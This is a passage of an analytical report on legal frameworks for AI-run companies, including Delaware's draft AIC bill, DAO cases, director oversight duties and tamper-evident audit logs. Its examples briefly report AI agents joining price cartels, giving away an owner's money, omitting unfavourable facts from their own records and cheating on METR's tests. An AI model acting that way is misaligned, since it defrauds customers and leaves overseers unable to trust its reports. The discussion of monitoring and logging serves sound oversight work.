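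LoPucki also argues that governments could not easily stop companies controlled by software. A company can form in one place and do business almost anywhere else, while the law of the place where it formed still governs its internal affairs. Governments earn fees from forming companies and compete for the business by imposing fewer requirements. If one state banned software-controlled companies, they could move to another. Bayern relies on the same feature when he points out that his methods need only one permissive state. LoPucki concludes that effective regulation would require governments to stop competing to sell company charters.

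Anonymity makes this worse, since most US states did not ask who owned the companies they created. LoPucki thought Congress was unlikely to pass a bill requiring owners to identify themselves, but it enacted such a law, the Corporate Transparency Act, in January 2021. Its reporting requirements took effect in January 2024. However, in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, which largely preserved the anonymity LoPucki had expected to continue.

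Bayern answers only part of this. He mentions LoPucki's warning but leaves the overall benefits and dangers of such companies "for another time". He replies that a company run by software is still subject to the law, since a state can regulate, sue or dissolve it, and that abuse is a reason to punish the abuse itself. People have long used ordinary LLCs to hide who owns expensive property, and nobody calls the LLC statutes absurd for that reason. He imagines a robot's company that buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours find out and object. If the company were dissolved, a court would have to decide who gets the house, even though the sale had wronged nobody.

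That answer works well for the house but poorly for the heater shop after its owner has left, because the power to dissolve a company helps only if an official knows the company is dangerous. Bayern points out that founders could rewrite an operating agreement when trouble came, or invent a member, and that courts would struggle to notice. This supports LoPucki's view. But an assassination broker doesn't need a company without owners, since an anonymous LLC with a human criminal behind it offers much the same cover. The greater danger of Bayern's methods is probably a business that began lawfully and carries on after everyone who could have stopped it has gone.

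### What courts did with DAOs

Courts have already dealt with organisations whose founders presented them as software. In a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), rules in blockchain software govern the business, and holders of its digital tokens vote on changes. Many DAOs never registered as companies, and some supporters hoped this would leave nobody to sue.

Ooki DAO offered leveraged trading in cryptocurrencies. Its founders first ran the business through an ordinary LLC and transferred control to token holders in 2021. According to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, they believed this would put the business beyond the reach of regulators. The CFTC sued the DAO in 2022. The DAO had no office or registered agent, so the CFTC delivered the papers through the help chat box on the website and a notice in the online forum. A federal judge in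 San Francisco told the CFTC to serve at least one identifiable token holder too, and it served the founders. The judge held that the DAO was an unincorporated association and could therefore be sued. Nobody defended the case, and in June 2023 the court ordered the DAO to pay $643,542, banned it from trading and ordered its website shut down.

That judgment was against the association and did not decide what individual token holders owed. In a separate case in San Diego, people who had lost money when hackers attacked Ooki, then called bZx, sued its token holders. They claimed that the token holders were partners in a general partnership, which would make each of them personally liable for its debts. In March 2023 the judge allowed the claim to proceed.

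In November 2024, a judge ruling on Lido DAO considered in more detail who counts as a partner. Lido lets people pool cryptocurrency to earn rewards for helping to run a blockchain. A man who had lost money on its tokens sued the DAO and four investment firms. The judge held that, if the man's allegations were true, Lido was a general partnership, and three of the firms could be partners because they had allegedly taken part in running it. He dismissed the claim against the fourth because the allegations about its involvement were insufficient. As in the San Diego case, the judge ruled only on the allegations, before any trial.

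When people do business together without choosing a legal form, the law may treat them as partners. If the owner of the heater shop had never registered a company, she would have no partners, but she would still owe the whole $400,000 herself. The DAO cases would be much less useful against a company that a founder had registered and then abandoned, because registration normally limits the owners' liability for the company's debts. The DAO cases also involved human members who could be pursued for payment. If AI agents held all the tokens, making the members pay would raise no money unless the agents had some.

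Some lawmakers have since given DAOs a registered form. Vermont allows an LLC to be governed through blockchain technology, as Bayern notes. Wyoming recognises DAOs as LLCs, and the Marshall Islands also gives them legal standing, according to Mentat's *The human-optional corporation*. Quinn observes that Delaware's proposal, unlike the state laws on blockchain companies, would specifically allow AI agents to serve as managers.

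### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

The AIC in the draft bill from the Delaware House of Representatives resembles an LLC with a single member and an AI agent as manager. It could pursue any lawful purpose except banking. Spotlight Delaware reported that the principal drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, said "fair enough" when asked whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, but added that he did not think any company would do that.

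The draft blocks both of Bayern's methods within the new form. An AIC with no members dissolves, and one AIC cannot be a member of another. But an ordinary Delaware LLC can own an AIC, and the draft does not expressly require a human at the top of the ownership chain. Someone could try to place an AIC under two LLCs that own each other. The owner must still have a human representative, and the application must name a human contact, so officials would at least have a person to ask about the ownership.

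During the trial, only an organisation could own an AIC. The draft generally lets individuals own one, but it admits only "entities" to the trial, a term that excludes individuals. The heater shop's owner would therefore have to form an ordinary company to own the AIC, which would put a second layer of limited liability between her and the tenth customer.

The draft lets an AIC test its business only with a "counterparty", which it defines as an entity. Read literally, this would prevent the shop from selling to private customers. That may be a drafting slip, because the draft also requires AICs to tell counterparties where to complain about consumer protection. If lawmakers intend the restriction, the trial would be much safer but would provide little evidence about shops.

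A committee with ten voting members, including the secretary of state, the attorney general and the chief justice of the state supreme court, would decide on admission. An applicant would describe the risks, submit a plan for winding the test down, swear that it could shut off the AI agent, and list the state laws it wanted to be exempt from. The committee could grant an exemption only if the agency responsible for that law agreed, and criminal and consumer-protection laws would always apply. It would normally decide within 30 days, and nobody could appeal. The chief justice's seat is awkward because disputes about an AIC's transactions would go to Delaware's Court of Chancery, and appeals from there go to the chief justice's own court. The draft allows the chief justice to send a designee instead.

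A successful applicant would have 24 months to complete its test. The owner would have to keep the AIC adequately funded, and the AIC would have to keep records and tell those it dealt with that it was a temporary test. The secretary of state could suspend the AIC immediately if there were reasonable grounds to believe that it was breaking the law or acting outside its approved purpose. A heater that had scorched a carpet might provide those grounds, but only if somebody reported it to the secretary of state.

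The bill had not reached the legislature by 19 November 2026, according to Quinn, and Spotlight Delaware expected its introduction in 2027. It would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house because it imposes a tax and fees. James Comer, the Republican chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, opposes it. On 26 October he wrote to Governor Matt Meyer to request documents on safety assessments and on industry's role in the plan. He warned that his investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do with AI, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter.

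### Argentina's non-human corporation

President Javier Milei of Argentina proposed a form of company in the *Financial Times*. According to Mentat's summary, AI agents or robots would run it, and it would need no human shareholder, owner or director. Argentina's bill goes further than Delaware's draft, which lets a company do without a human manager, because it also lets the company do without a human owner.

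The bill still keeps some people involved. The company must have a human representative and, if money-laundering rules apply to its business, a compliance officer. The promoter, who sets the company up, has unlimited liability at formation.

These people would be of limited help to the tenth customer. The representative could be the student who is paid $200 a month to forward letters and cannot see the inbox. The promoter is the most promising person to pursue, but liability from forming a company may not extend to a heater it starts selling a year later. A household goods shop would probably fall outside the money-laundering rules and so need no compliance officer.

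Having no owner also makes harm harder to prevent. Someone who has put $50,000 into a shop has a reason to check what it is doing, although the owner of the heater shop checked only the bank balance. A representative on a fixed fee has less reason to check, unless the law makes the post risky enough to take seriously. In that case, few people would accept it for a low fee, and those who did would want access to the inbox.

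### Laws against AI personhood

Some US states have instead passed laws against treating AI as a legal person. In 2022, Idaho barred granting personhood to AI, animals or features of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah prohibited its government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person.

These laws would probably do little to stop Bayern's methods, because the software never becomes a legal person. The LLC is the legal person, as it would be with a human manager, and the software only determines what the LLC does. The same is broadly true of an AIC. A ban on AI personhood prevents an AI agent from owning the heater shop in its own name, but the agent does not need to own the shop to run it.

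A ban on holding office would have more effect. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would deny AI systems legal personhood and bar them from serving as a company's officer, director or manager. It would rule out the AIC as a local company form, but it would not stop an owner from naming herself as manager and letting software make every decision, as in the heater shop. Such a law may still be worth having because she could no longer tell an inspector that running the company was somebody else's job, though she might read no more of the complaints than before.

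Such a law would also be hard to apply to companies formed elsewhere. Ohio can punish a Delaware company that sells dangerous heaters to people in Ohio, but by long tradition it lets Delaware decide who may manage the company. LoPucki worries that companies can avoid a state's rules by forming in another state, which is one reason a federal law of the kind Comer has threatened would matter more than another state ban.

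### Where each form needs a human

The table compares the forms by the people they need, including the A-corp, the scholarly proposal for companies that people own and AIs run.

| Form | Human needed to start it | Human needed while it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LLC with one member | Someone to file the papers | Usually an owner, directly or through another company |
| LLC without members | A founder | None, if courts accept the arrangement |
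| Two LLCs that own each other | A founder | None |
| Unregistered DAO | People who launch the software | None by design, but courts may treat active token holders as partners |
| Delaware's AIC | A human contact for the applicant | A representative of the owner, which may itself be a company |
| Argentina's non-human corporation | A promoter | A representative, and sometimes a compliance officer |
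| A-corp | An identifiable owner | An identifiable owner |

None of these forms expressly requires a person to read customers' complaints. They differ in whether an inspector can find a person afterwards, and in whether that person has money at stake or any power over the AI manager. The A-corp makes it easiest to find someone, because its purpose is to tie an AI agent's actions to a human owner. An AIC makes it nearly as easy if there is a person behind the company that owns it. In Argentina, the inspector could find a representative with neither money in the firm nor control of it.

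### The argument from registration

Supporters of the new forms mostly compare them with anonymous software. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that a ban on autonomous commerce would fail and drive the activity offshore, onto infrastructure that no court can reach. If the law instead gives an AI-run business a recognised identity, they argue, there is a specific entity to hold responsible and sue for damages, and officials can see what it does. Milei defends Argentina's proposal on similar grounds.

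The Ooki DAO case supports the argument for registration, because a regulator had to serve a lawsuit through a chat box and nobody came to court. An AIC would have a registered agent with a staffed office in Delaware, and that agent would have to know how to reach the owner's human representative. Registration could also help businesses that deal with an AI manager. For example, a wholesaler that receives an order for 500 heaters could check that the buyer is registered and refuse the order if it is not.

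The heater shop, however, is a registered company with a known owner, as many AI-run firms are likely to be, so the tenth customer already has someone to sue. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the Delaware committee behind the proposal, overstated the gap in accountability when he told its June meeting that no clear party answers when AI agents' transactions go wrong. For a firm like this, an AIC should be compared with the LLC that the owner already has.

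On that comparison, the AIC has real advantages. It would have to hold a minimum amount of capital and keep a record of its manager's actions, and a named official could shut it down quickly. In return, its owner would get stronger protection from liability than an ordinary LLC provides. Under the draft, if the AIC had adequate capital, a court could not make the owner pay merely because the company was her instrument or agent, with exceptions that include fraud and wilful lawbreaking. Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that the incentive to join the trial is the chance to test an autonomous business with a liability shield. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the *Financial Times* that the shield seemed excessively generous and that its supporters had not justified it well enough, according to TechSpot.

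The people who most need watching are the least likely to register. Someone who wants to run LoPucki's assassination brokerage will not apply to a committee that includes the attorney general. She can use an anonymous LLC, or a pair of them, which the Delaware draft would still allow. Nay's own argument that existing law does not clearly prevent an AI agent from running a company weakens his proposal further, because an owner who dislikes the AIC's conditions can use an existing company form instead. The trial would mostly attract firms that wanted an exemption, a stronger shield or the prestige of official approval.

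The promoters have interests of their own. Taxes and fees on companies bring Delaware more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told the June meeting that a new company form would be a "huge benefit" to the state's income. Nay's company, Norm Ai, leads the public-private partnership that is developing the framework. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that the official who would run the scheme and the founder of the firm building it jointly wrote the public case for it. Their argument could still be right, but the competition for charters that LoPucki described gives the state a reason to make the form attractive to owners.

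A trial could replace some of this speculation with evidence. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that legislators will have a full record on which to decide when it ends, but the draft's timetable makes that doubtful. The trial would begin up to six months after enactment and last 30 months, so it could end in month 36, when the act expires. The committee's final report would be due up to six months after the last test, which could be month 42. Legislators might have to decide whether to extend the law before reading the report, or find that the duty to publish it had lapsed. The committee may publish interim reports but does not have to. Only firms admitted in the first six months could use their full 24 months.

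The argument from registration would be stronger if every AI-run firm had to register, because owners could then no longer avoid the conditions by keeping an LLC. But lawmakers would have to define an AI-run firm in a way that owners could not easily evade, and Bayern doubts that they could draw a workable line between autonomous and nearly autonomous companies. An owner who approved the AI manager's decisions once a week without reading them could claim that a human managed the firm, so lawmakers would also have to specify how much attention counts as managing.

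## Duties of owners and managers when software decides

The law already sets a standard for how much attention people must pay when they run companies for others. Directors cannot watch everything their employees do, and fiduciary duties make up for some of that lack of oversight. Cheong, Hua and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that people can trust those who act for them, even with little oversight, because these duties exist and can be enforced. An AI manager can do much of what the duties require, but nobody can enforce them against it. The owner therefore has to rely less on trust and more on limits she sets in advance.

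### Loyalty, care and oversight

Suppose the heater shop were a Delaware corporation with three human directors. Their duty of loyalty would rule out deals that favour their relatives. It would also forbid them to knowingly break the law, even if the shareholders profited. Their duty of care would require them to inform themselves before deciding, for instance by reading the heater's safety certificate. If they did so and the heater proved dangerous anyway, they would probably not be liable, because courts presume that directors made an informed decision in good faith. This presumption, the business judgment rule, encourages directors to decide freely, as *AI In The C-Suite* (2026) explains. Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on experts.

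Relying on others does not excuse directors from asking questions. In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, gives the example of Enron, which set up special companies to compensate it if its share price fell. Because these companies were funded almost entirely with Enron's own shares, the protection would have lost its value just when Enron needed it, but the board apparently never had anyone explain how it worked. Strine likewise wants directors to ask how their company uses AI to make money. A bank's directors, for example, should see the loan-screening software at work from both the customer's side and the loan officer's.

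Much of the harm that companies do comes from matters on which no board ever voted. The duty of oversight covers these. It takes its name from *Caremark*, a Delaware case of 1996, and directors can breach it in two ways. *2024 Caremark Developments*, on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, gives the courts' wording:

1. The directors "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls".
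2. They had such a system but "consciously failed to monitor or oversee its operations".

BCLP, a law firm, gives examples of two kinds of breach. In the first, the directors of an ice-cream maker had no system for bringing food-safety problems to the board. In the second, the directors of the drug company Clovis Oncology allegedly received warnings about a clinical trial and ignored them. Both kinds of breach require bad faith, so even serious carelessness is not enough.

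Bad faith is hard to prove. On 13 August 2026 a Delaware court dismissed a claim against Boeing's directors and officers over the panel that blew out of one of the company's planes in January 2024. Shareholders alleged that the board had ignored dozens of warnings, but the court held that the board had set up robust reporting and used its judgement, according to the law firm Skadden in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026).

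The heater shop's owner is in a different position from Boeing's board. She read none of the nine complaints, so she cannot have consciously ignored them. Her failure is of the first kind, because she had no system for bringing safety complaints to any human. Mondaq reports that the court in a case about the drug maker Teligent noted a tension between these two accusations, because the worse a company's reporting is, the harder it is to show that directors knew what they were ignoring. A court might find bad faith in the complete absence of reporting at a shop that sells electrical goods, since Delaware judges ask more of directors where a risk is central to the business.

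Officers, the senior managers below the board, also have a duty of oversight. They must report serious warnings to the directors. The AI manager did an officer's job, and by this standard it should have told the owner about the scorched carpet.

### Duties that need a person

Delaware requires every corporate director to be a natural person, meaning a human being. Its LLC law has no such rule for managers, which is one reason proposals for AI-run firms start from the LLC. Some companies elsewhere have already given software a senior title. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, an investment firm in Hong Kong, announced that it had appointed a program called VITAL to its board, and the Chinese company NetDragon has named an AI system, Tang Yu, as chief executive. Romanova (2025) lists these appointments in *Development of Management Systems Using Artificial Intelligence Systems and Machine Learning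 Methods* and adds that no country has rules for such systems. The titles are therefore weak evidence of what duties the software has.

An AI manager can meet many of the demands of the duty of care. It can read every complaint on the day it arrives and check a safety certificate against the relevant standard before each order, which few human directors would do. It may still forget things, as Luna forgot its own policy on lateness. An AI manager can also act disloyally, even though it has no relatives to favour. Claudius gave away its owner's money to customers who asked politely, and Claude Opus 5 joined price cartels. A human director who knowingly joined a price cartel would be disloyal under Delaware law, however much the company earned.

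Good faith depends on what a person knew and why she acted, and courts have no settled way to determine either for a language model. Lawsuits, removal and shame deter a human director but not an AI manager, which has nothing to lose. Removing the AI only protects the business from its future mistakes. Kanojia (2026) concludes that there is not yet a coherent legal theory of who is accountable when an AI system breaches the duties that a human officer would have owed.

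*Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, by the law professor Robert Rhee (2025), imagines a self-aware AI that the law recognises as a person, so that it could serve as a director. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?* (Rhee, 2026) argues that an AI manager is a "nonstarter" if it cannot fulfil a manager's core legal duty. Its remedies are contracts that impose fiduciary duties on the AI, the owner's approval of specific matters, close monitoring and a power of removal. Potential liability to outsiders would give the owner a reason to monitor.

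Delaware's draft does not require AI to become a legal person. If AI is not a legal person, a contract with the AI manager would amount to an instruction in its settings, and Rhee's other remedies all depend on the owner taking action.

### The arithmetic of approval

Having a person approve each decision would be the simplest way to restore human control, but a busy business would need many reviewers. Suppose the heater shop grows until its AI manager makes 2,000 decisions a day, counting every price change, order and reply to a customer. At two minutes each, one person working eight hours without a break could check 240, so the shop would need nine full-time reviewers. If the owner checked them all herself in an eight-hour day, she would have about 14 seconds for each, and would be a nominal human who takes the blame for decisions she had no time to judge.

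Checking a random sample takes less time but tends to miss rare patterns. Reading 1% of the decisions takes the owner 40 minutes a day, and the chance that her sample includes any of the nine heater refunds is 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 8.6%. A single refund might look like an isolated fault, and the chance of seeing two or more is about 0.3%. A program that counts safety complaints by product would detect the pattern at the second complaint, if it recognised both messages as safety complaints.

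Approval takes time even when the AI manager is right. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) observe in *Regulating AI Agents* that close oversight can be expensive enough to remove the main reason for using an agent, its ability to work by itself.

### Limits, alarms and a way to stop

An owner can save her attention for a few decisions if she settles others beforehand. She should begin with the firm's purpose. If she tells the AI manager to run the shop at a profit, customers' safety matters only so far as it affects profit. She could instead tell the AI manager to sell only goods that it has good reason to think safe, and to withdraw a product when in doubt.

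Under Delaware's draft, an AIC must file a reasonably detailed statement of purpose and has power to act only within it. The owner can become personally liable if she lets the company do business that she knew or should have known was outside the statement. An owner whose statement covered only kitchen textiles would have a strong reason to notice a heater on her website. But a statement covering "household goods" would include the heater, so owners will want broad statements unless officials insist on detail.

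Limits on the AI manager's powers work best when separate software enforces them. For example, the shop's website could block the listing of any new electrical product until the owner approves it. If the AI manager proposes three a week and she spends 20 minutes on each, reviewing them takes her an hour a week.

An alarm also should not depend entirely on the system it monitors. If the AI manager files a complaint about "a funny smell" under packaging, an alarm that counts only what the manager labels a safety complaint will not go off. The alarm should check the customers' original messages. Matera (2026), in *Algorithmic Oversight*, argues that directors must also respond to signs that the monitoring has failed, such as a conflict between the software's reports and outside evidence. In the heater shop, one such sign would be a rise in refunds for one product without a safety alarm. Matera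 adds in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that a fall in alerts may be as worrying as a rise.

Someone has to respond to the alarm. If the owner is on holiday, the heater should come off sale automatically until a person decides otherwise, so that her absence does no harm. The Boeing decision should reassure a little any owner who worries that alarms increase her legal risk because she could no longer say she had not known. The court declined to treat the board's thorough reporting as evidence of disloyalty. She would be at greater legal risk if she received the warnings and did nothing.

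Finally, the owner must be able to stop the AI manager. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that an emergency switch requires someone to anticipate the events that should trigger it, and reversing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to. Stopping sales of the heater is easy, but if 300 customers already have one at home, switching off the AI manager would not warn them and might leave nobody to send the recall notice. The owner needs a list of buyers and a way to reach them that works without the AI manager. The shut-off oath in Delaware's draft covers only the end of the test or an official suspension, and does not specify when the owner should use the switch on her own initiative.

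With these measures, the owner might spend an hour a week on new products, another hour on alarms, and under five hours reviewing a 1% sample. Reviewing everything would take about 467 hours a week.

### Human oversight in the EU

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the AI systems it classifies as high-risk. A system's provider must design it so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. A business that uses the system, which the Act calls a deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The deployer must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and suspend its use if it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

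These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk uses, including employment and credit assessment. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the date from 2 August 2026. For high-risk systems inside products such as medical devices, the rules will apply from August 2028.

Selling heaters is not on the high-risk list, so these duties would not apply to most of what the heater shop does. If Mona, the agent that runs the café in Stockholm, screened job applicants, the duties would probably apply to that work. The same agent may therefore need human oversight for hiring a waiter but not for buying electrical equipment.

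Gardhouse and colleagues find a gap even where the rules apply. The provider must build in or specify oversight measures, but the Act does not clearly oblige the deployer to carry them out. A strict court might still hold the deployer to those measures, because deployers must follow the instructions for use and a provider could include the measures there. The other criticism is harder to answer. The Act assumes that a person can follow what a system is doing in time to intervene, but no one can do that for each of 2,000 decisions a day.

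### The owner's duties in Delaware's draft

In most companies, managers owe fiduciary duties and ordinary shareholders do not. Section 81-405 of the draft from the Delaware House of Representatives instead makes the owner owe the AIC duties of loyalty and care. Section 81-301 requires the AI manager to follow the operating agreement and the act, and to document its actions. General law might also impose a duty of loyalty on the AI manager, because the draft makes it the company's agent, but a court could not collect damages from the AI.

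Placing the duties on the owner makes sense because a court can reach her, but she writes the operating agreement that governs them. The draft bars the agreement from excusing bad faith or wilful misconduct, but not carelessness. An owner who never opened the inbox could therefore rely on a clause she wrote herself. The presumption that the AI manager and the AIC know everything in the inbox does not extend to her. A court would probably look to *Caremark* to decide how much she should have arranged to learn, but no Delaware court had decided a *Caremark* claim about AI oversight by 14 May 2026, according to Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*.

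The draft is weakest on enforcement. Suppose an AIC's owner makes it pay $30,000 to another of her companies for advice it never receives. She has breached her duty of loyalty, and the AIC has a claim against her. But under section 81-702, only the owner may sue in the AIC's name, so she would have to sue herself. If a company has several owners, one of them can often sue on its behalf, but an AIC has only one owner. The AI manager could not sue her either, although Zeberkiewicz, the draft's principal author, told Spotlight Delaware that AI agents could file lawsuits.

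A creditor, the secretary of state or the attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve the AIC for cause, and the court may order a different remedy instead, which might include repayment. They would first have to find out about the $30,000. The AI manager would have that information, but the draft does not require it to report the owner, and she can change its training.

The tenth customer might have a stronger remedy. The owner must keep the AIC adequately capitalised, which includes keeping its assets above its liabilities, and section 81-403 lets a creditor enforce that duty. Read literally, the section would let a customer who had won $400,000 in court force the owner to put more than $340,000 into a company that had only $60,000. That would remove most of the owner's limited liability, which another section of the draft affirms. Lawmakers should decide which result they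 want before a court has to rule on it.

The draft also makes the AIC cover the owner's costs and liabilities in lawsuits over her role, unless they arise from a breach of her duties or an improper payout. Inside the company, only the owner or the AI manager she appointed can decide whether she breached her duties.

During the trial, the owner would itself be a company, so the duties would fall first on another legal entity. Strine proposes that when companies without human managers use AI, the law should trace the chain of ownership up to human investors and managers. A simpler fix would let creditors or the attorney general sue in the AIC's name when the owner took the money.

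### Whose interests the firm serves

A duty to the AIC also requires some idea of what is good for it. Under shareholder theory, which Milton Friedman defended in a 1970 essay, managers should earn as much as they can for the owners within the law and ethical custom. Supporters add that shareholders get only what remains after the company has paid everyone else, so a larger remainder should not come at others' expense. Under stakeholder theory, which R. Edward Freeman developed in the 1980s, managers should give weight to the interests of everyone their decisions affect, including workers and customers.

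An AI manager can reach opposite decisions under the two theories. Suppose each heater earns the shop $15, and one in 5,000 starts a fire that does $400,000 of damage. The average damage is $80 per heater, so a manager that counted the customers' losses would stop selling it. But the company has only $60,000 to lose, so its own average loss is $12 per heater. Ignoring any business the shop would lose after a fire, a manager that counted only the owner's money would keep selling it.

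Strine calls the argument that shareholders come last "nonsense". Companies pay out profits for years, and shareholders keep the money if the product later turns out to be harmful, as happened with tobacco and asbestos. The heater sales would also be wrong under Friedman's theory, because it requires managers to respect ethical custom. An AI manager will do so only if its training or instructions lead it to.

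Davis (2026), a professor at the University of Michigan's business school, warns in *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees* about "algorithmic corporations" that pursue only shareholder value. Such a firm would pay each worker the least they would accept and charge each customer the most they would pay. On some American apps, nurses already bid against one another for hospital shifts. Davis also cites a study in which 40 volunteers ordered the same goods from the same stores through Instacart at the same time and got different prices. Instacart replied that it had set the differences at random, so they were not tailored to the customer.

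The practices that worry Davis already occur at companies run by people, so human management has not prevented them. AI could make these practices cheaper and more precise. But pursuing profit does not always lead to ruthless conduct, as GPT-6 Astra showed by making a profit honestly. Davis thinks governments can prevent the worst outcomes through labour law, limits on price discrimination, and company law that bars non-human owners. Labour law and limits on price discrimination would bind a firm whether people or AI managed it.

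Stakeholder theory also makes managers hard to hold accountable, because a manager who must serve everyone can defend almost any decision by naming somebody it helped. An AI manager that kept the heater on sale, for example, could point to the customers who wanted cheap heating. A fixed rule, such as withdrawing any product after two reports of overheating, is easier for an inspector to check than an instruction to balance interests. The owner of an AIC could put that rule in the operating agreement, and the AI manager would have to follow it. However, the draft lets the AIC and the owner enforce the agreement but does not mention the customers the rule protects.

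*AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (Marks, 2026) would give some customers their own claim against a business that deploys an AI system. It argues that the business owes fiduciary duties within the scope of what the system actually undertook, and that standard terms of service should not be able to remove them. The shop might therefore owe loyalty and care to a customer who asked the AI manager whether the heater was safe to leave on overnight and trusted its answer, but probably not to one who simply clicked "buy".

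## Records and audit

In January the owner of the heater shop might tell the inspector that she had set sensible limits and the AI manager had kept to them. The inspector could check this only against records that neither the owner nor the AI manager could change unnoticed. An AI-run firm can keep much fuller records than a human manager would, because software can save every message the AI manager receives and every step it takes. But the AI manager writes part of that record itself, and in experiments in 2026 AI agents left out facts that counted against them.

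### The ninth complaint

Suppose the ninth complaint, with the photograph of the scorched carpet, arrives on 27 November. The shop's software passes it to the AI manager together with the owner's instructions. Within a minute, the AI manager looks up the order, refunds $40, sends an apology and closes the complaint. The inspector needs the following entries to reconstruct these steps two months later.

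| Log entry | On 27 November | What an auditor compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The customer's message and photograph | The email provider's copy |
| Instructions | Run the shop at a profit; the installer's settings | The version the owner approved |
| Model version | The release in use that day | The developer's usage records |
| Tool calls | Order found, $40 refunded, complaint closed | The payment company's statement |
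| Stated reasons | "Refund within policy, customer satisfied" | The message and the tool calls |
| Approvals | None, because refunds under $100 needed none | The permissions the owner had granted |

A tool call is a request from the model to another program, such as one that issues refunds. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says developers of agents should log inputs, tool calls, outcomes and the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) says the log should also include the purpose a human approved and the permissions in force at the time of each call.

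Approvals are easy to overlook because people often give them by email or in conversation. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a fictional bank whose chatbot answers questions about mortgages. Months after the launch, a customer complains that the chatbot recommended an unsuitable loan. The bank needs to know which version of the model was in use that day, which instructions and settings it had, who approved them, and whether anyone had made an emergency change. In many companies, that information is scattered across engineers' tools, configuration files and email threads. Ojewale and colleagues therefore want approvals and waivers recorded in the same log as the technical events, each with its reasons and the name of the person who gave it.

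The table leaves out the most important event in the heater shop, the AI manager's failure to withdraw the heater, because a log of actions does not record inaction. The log should therefore also record the state of the shop whenever a safety complaint arrives. In this case, it would show that the heater was on sale, that 212 had been sold, and that there had been eight earlier complaints. An auditor could then see what information was available to the AI manager when it did nothing.

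When the AI manager delegates work to another agent, both agents' logs need matching entries. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends logging who made the request, the task, the authorisation, the time and the outcome. Where several companies' agents work together, the Singapore document makes whoever runs the coordinating software responsible for keeping the trail coherent. In the heater shop, that would probably be the owner, though only the installer would know how to do it.

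### Who holds the log

If the AI manager could edit its own log, it could remove the ninth complaint, and so could anyone who broke into the system. A cybersecurity centre at the US standards agency NIST has called for logs that agents cannot tamper with, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. The owner should not be able to edit the log either, because she has the strongest motive to delete something after a fire.

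The usual protection is storage that accepts new entries but refuses changes, combined with a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and changing one comma in the text gives a completely different code. In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's code from the entry itself and the code before it:

code(*n*) = H(entry(*n*), code(*n* − 1))

If somebody deletes entry 412, the code stored with entry 413 no longer matches. To hide the deletion, the forger has to recalculate every later code, which takes seconds for anyone who controls the whole log. The shop can prevent this by sending its latest code every night to an outsider such as its insurer, because the forger cannot change the insurer's copy. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes using a blockchain instead, so that nobody has to trust a single outsider. A forger can still rewrite entries made since the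 last code went out.

A hash chain reveals changes to the log, but it cannot reveal that an entry was false from the start or was never made. If the complaints tool discarded the photograph before logging the message, every code would still match. An auditor can look for such gaps by comparing totals. If the email provider delivered 61 messages on 27 November and the log contains 60, one message is missing from the log.

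### Accounts, conduct and staged tests

In 2020 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues set out a procedure for companies to audit their own algorithms before releasing them. Later proposals rely more on outsiders and cover agents that keep acting after release. Because "audit" can mean several things, an owner who pays for one kind may wrongly believe she has bought another.

A financial audit checks whether the accounts give a fair picture of the business. In the heater shop, the auditor would confirm that nine refunds of $40 left the bank and that the books show $360. She might well discover a $30,000 payment to another of the owner's companies for advice that nobody received. She would have little reason to ask why customers had returned heaters, since $360 is too small to matter to the accounts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) mentions a persistent "expectations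 gap" in financial auditing, where the public believes an audit guarantees the absence of fraud but auditors promise much less.

An audit of conduct compares what the firm did with the rules it was supposed to follow, such as product-safety law, its operating agreement and the owner's instructions. If the shop had a rule that two reports of overheating suspend a product, the auditor would only need to show that the second report arrived on 9 November and the heater was still on sale on 27 November. Without such a rule, the auditor would have to argue what a reasonable seller would have done. An audit of conduct can uncover patterns nobody noticed at the time, but only in situations that have already arisen. If no customer has reported a gas leak, the log contains nothing about how the AI manager would respond to one.

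Staged tests can fill that gap. The auditor copies the shop, sends the copy invented complaints about gas leaks, and sees what the AI manager does before anyone is hurt. She can also change one detail at a time, such as making the dangerous product the shop's most profitable one.

An auditor's results depend heavily on how she words and scores her tests. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tried to measure the length of tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the tasks take a person. The model often cheated. Counting cheating as failure gave about 11 hours, and counting it as success gave more than 270. Leaving out those attempts gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats. In the heater shop, an auditor would have to decide beforehand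 whether an AI manager passes if it keeps selling the heater but adds a warning to the product page.

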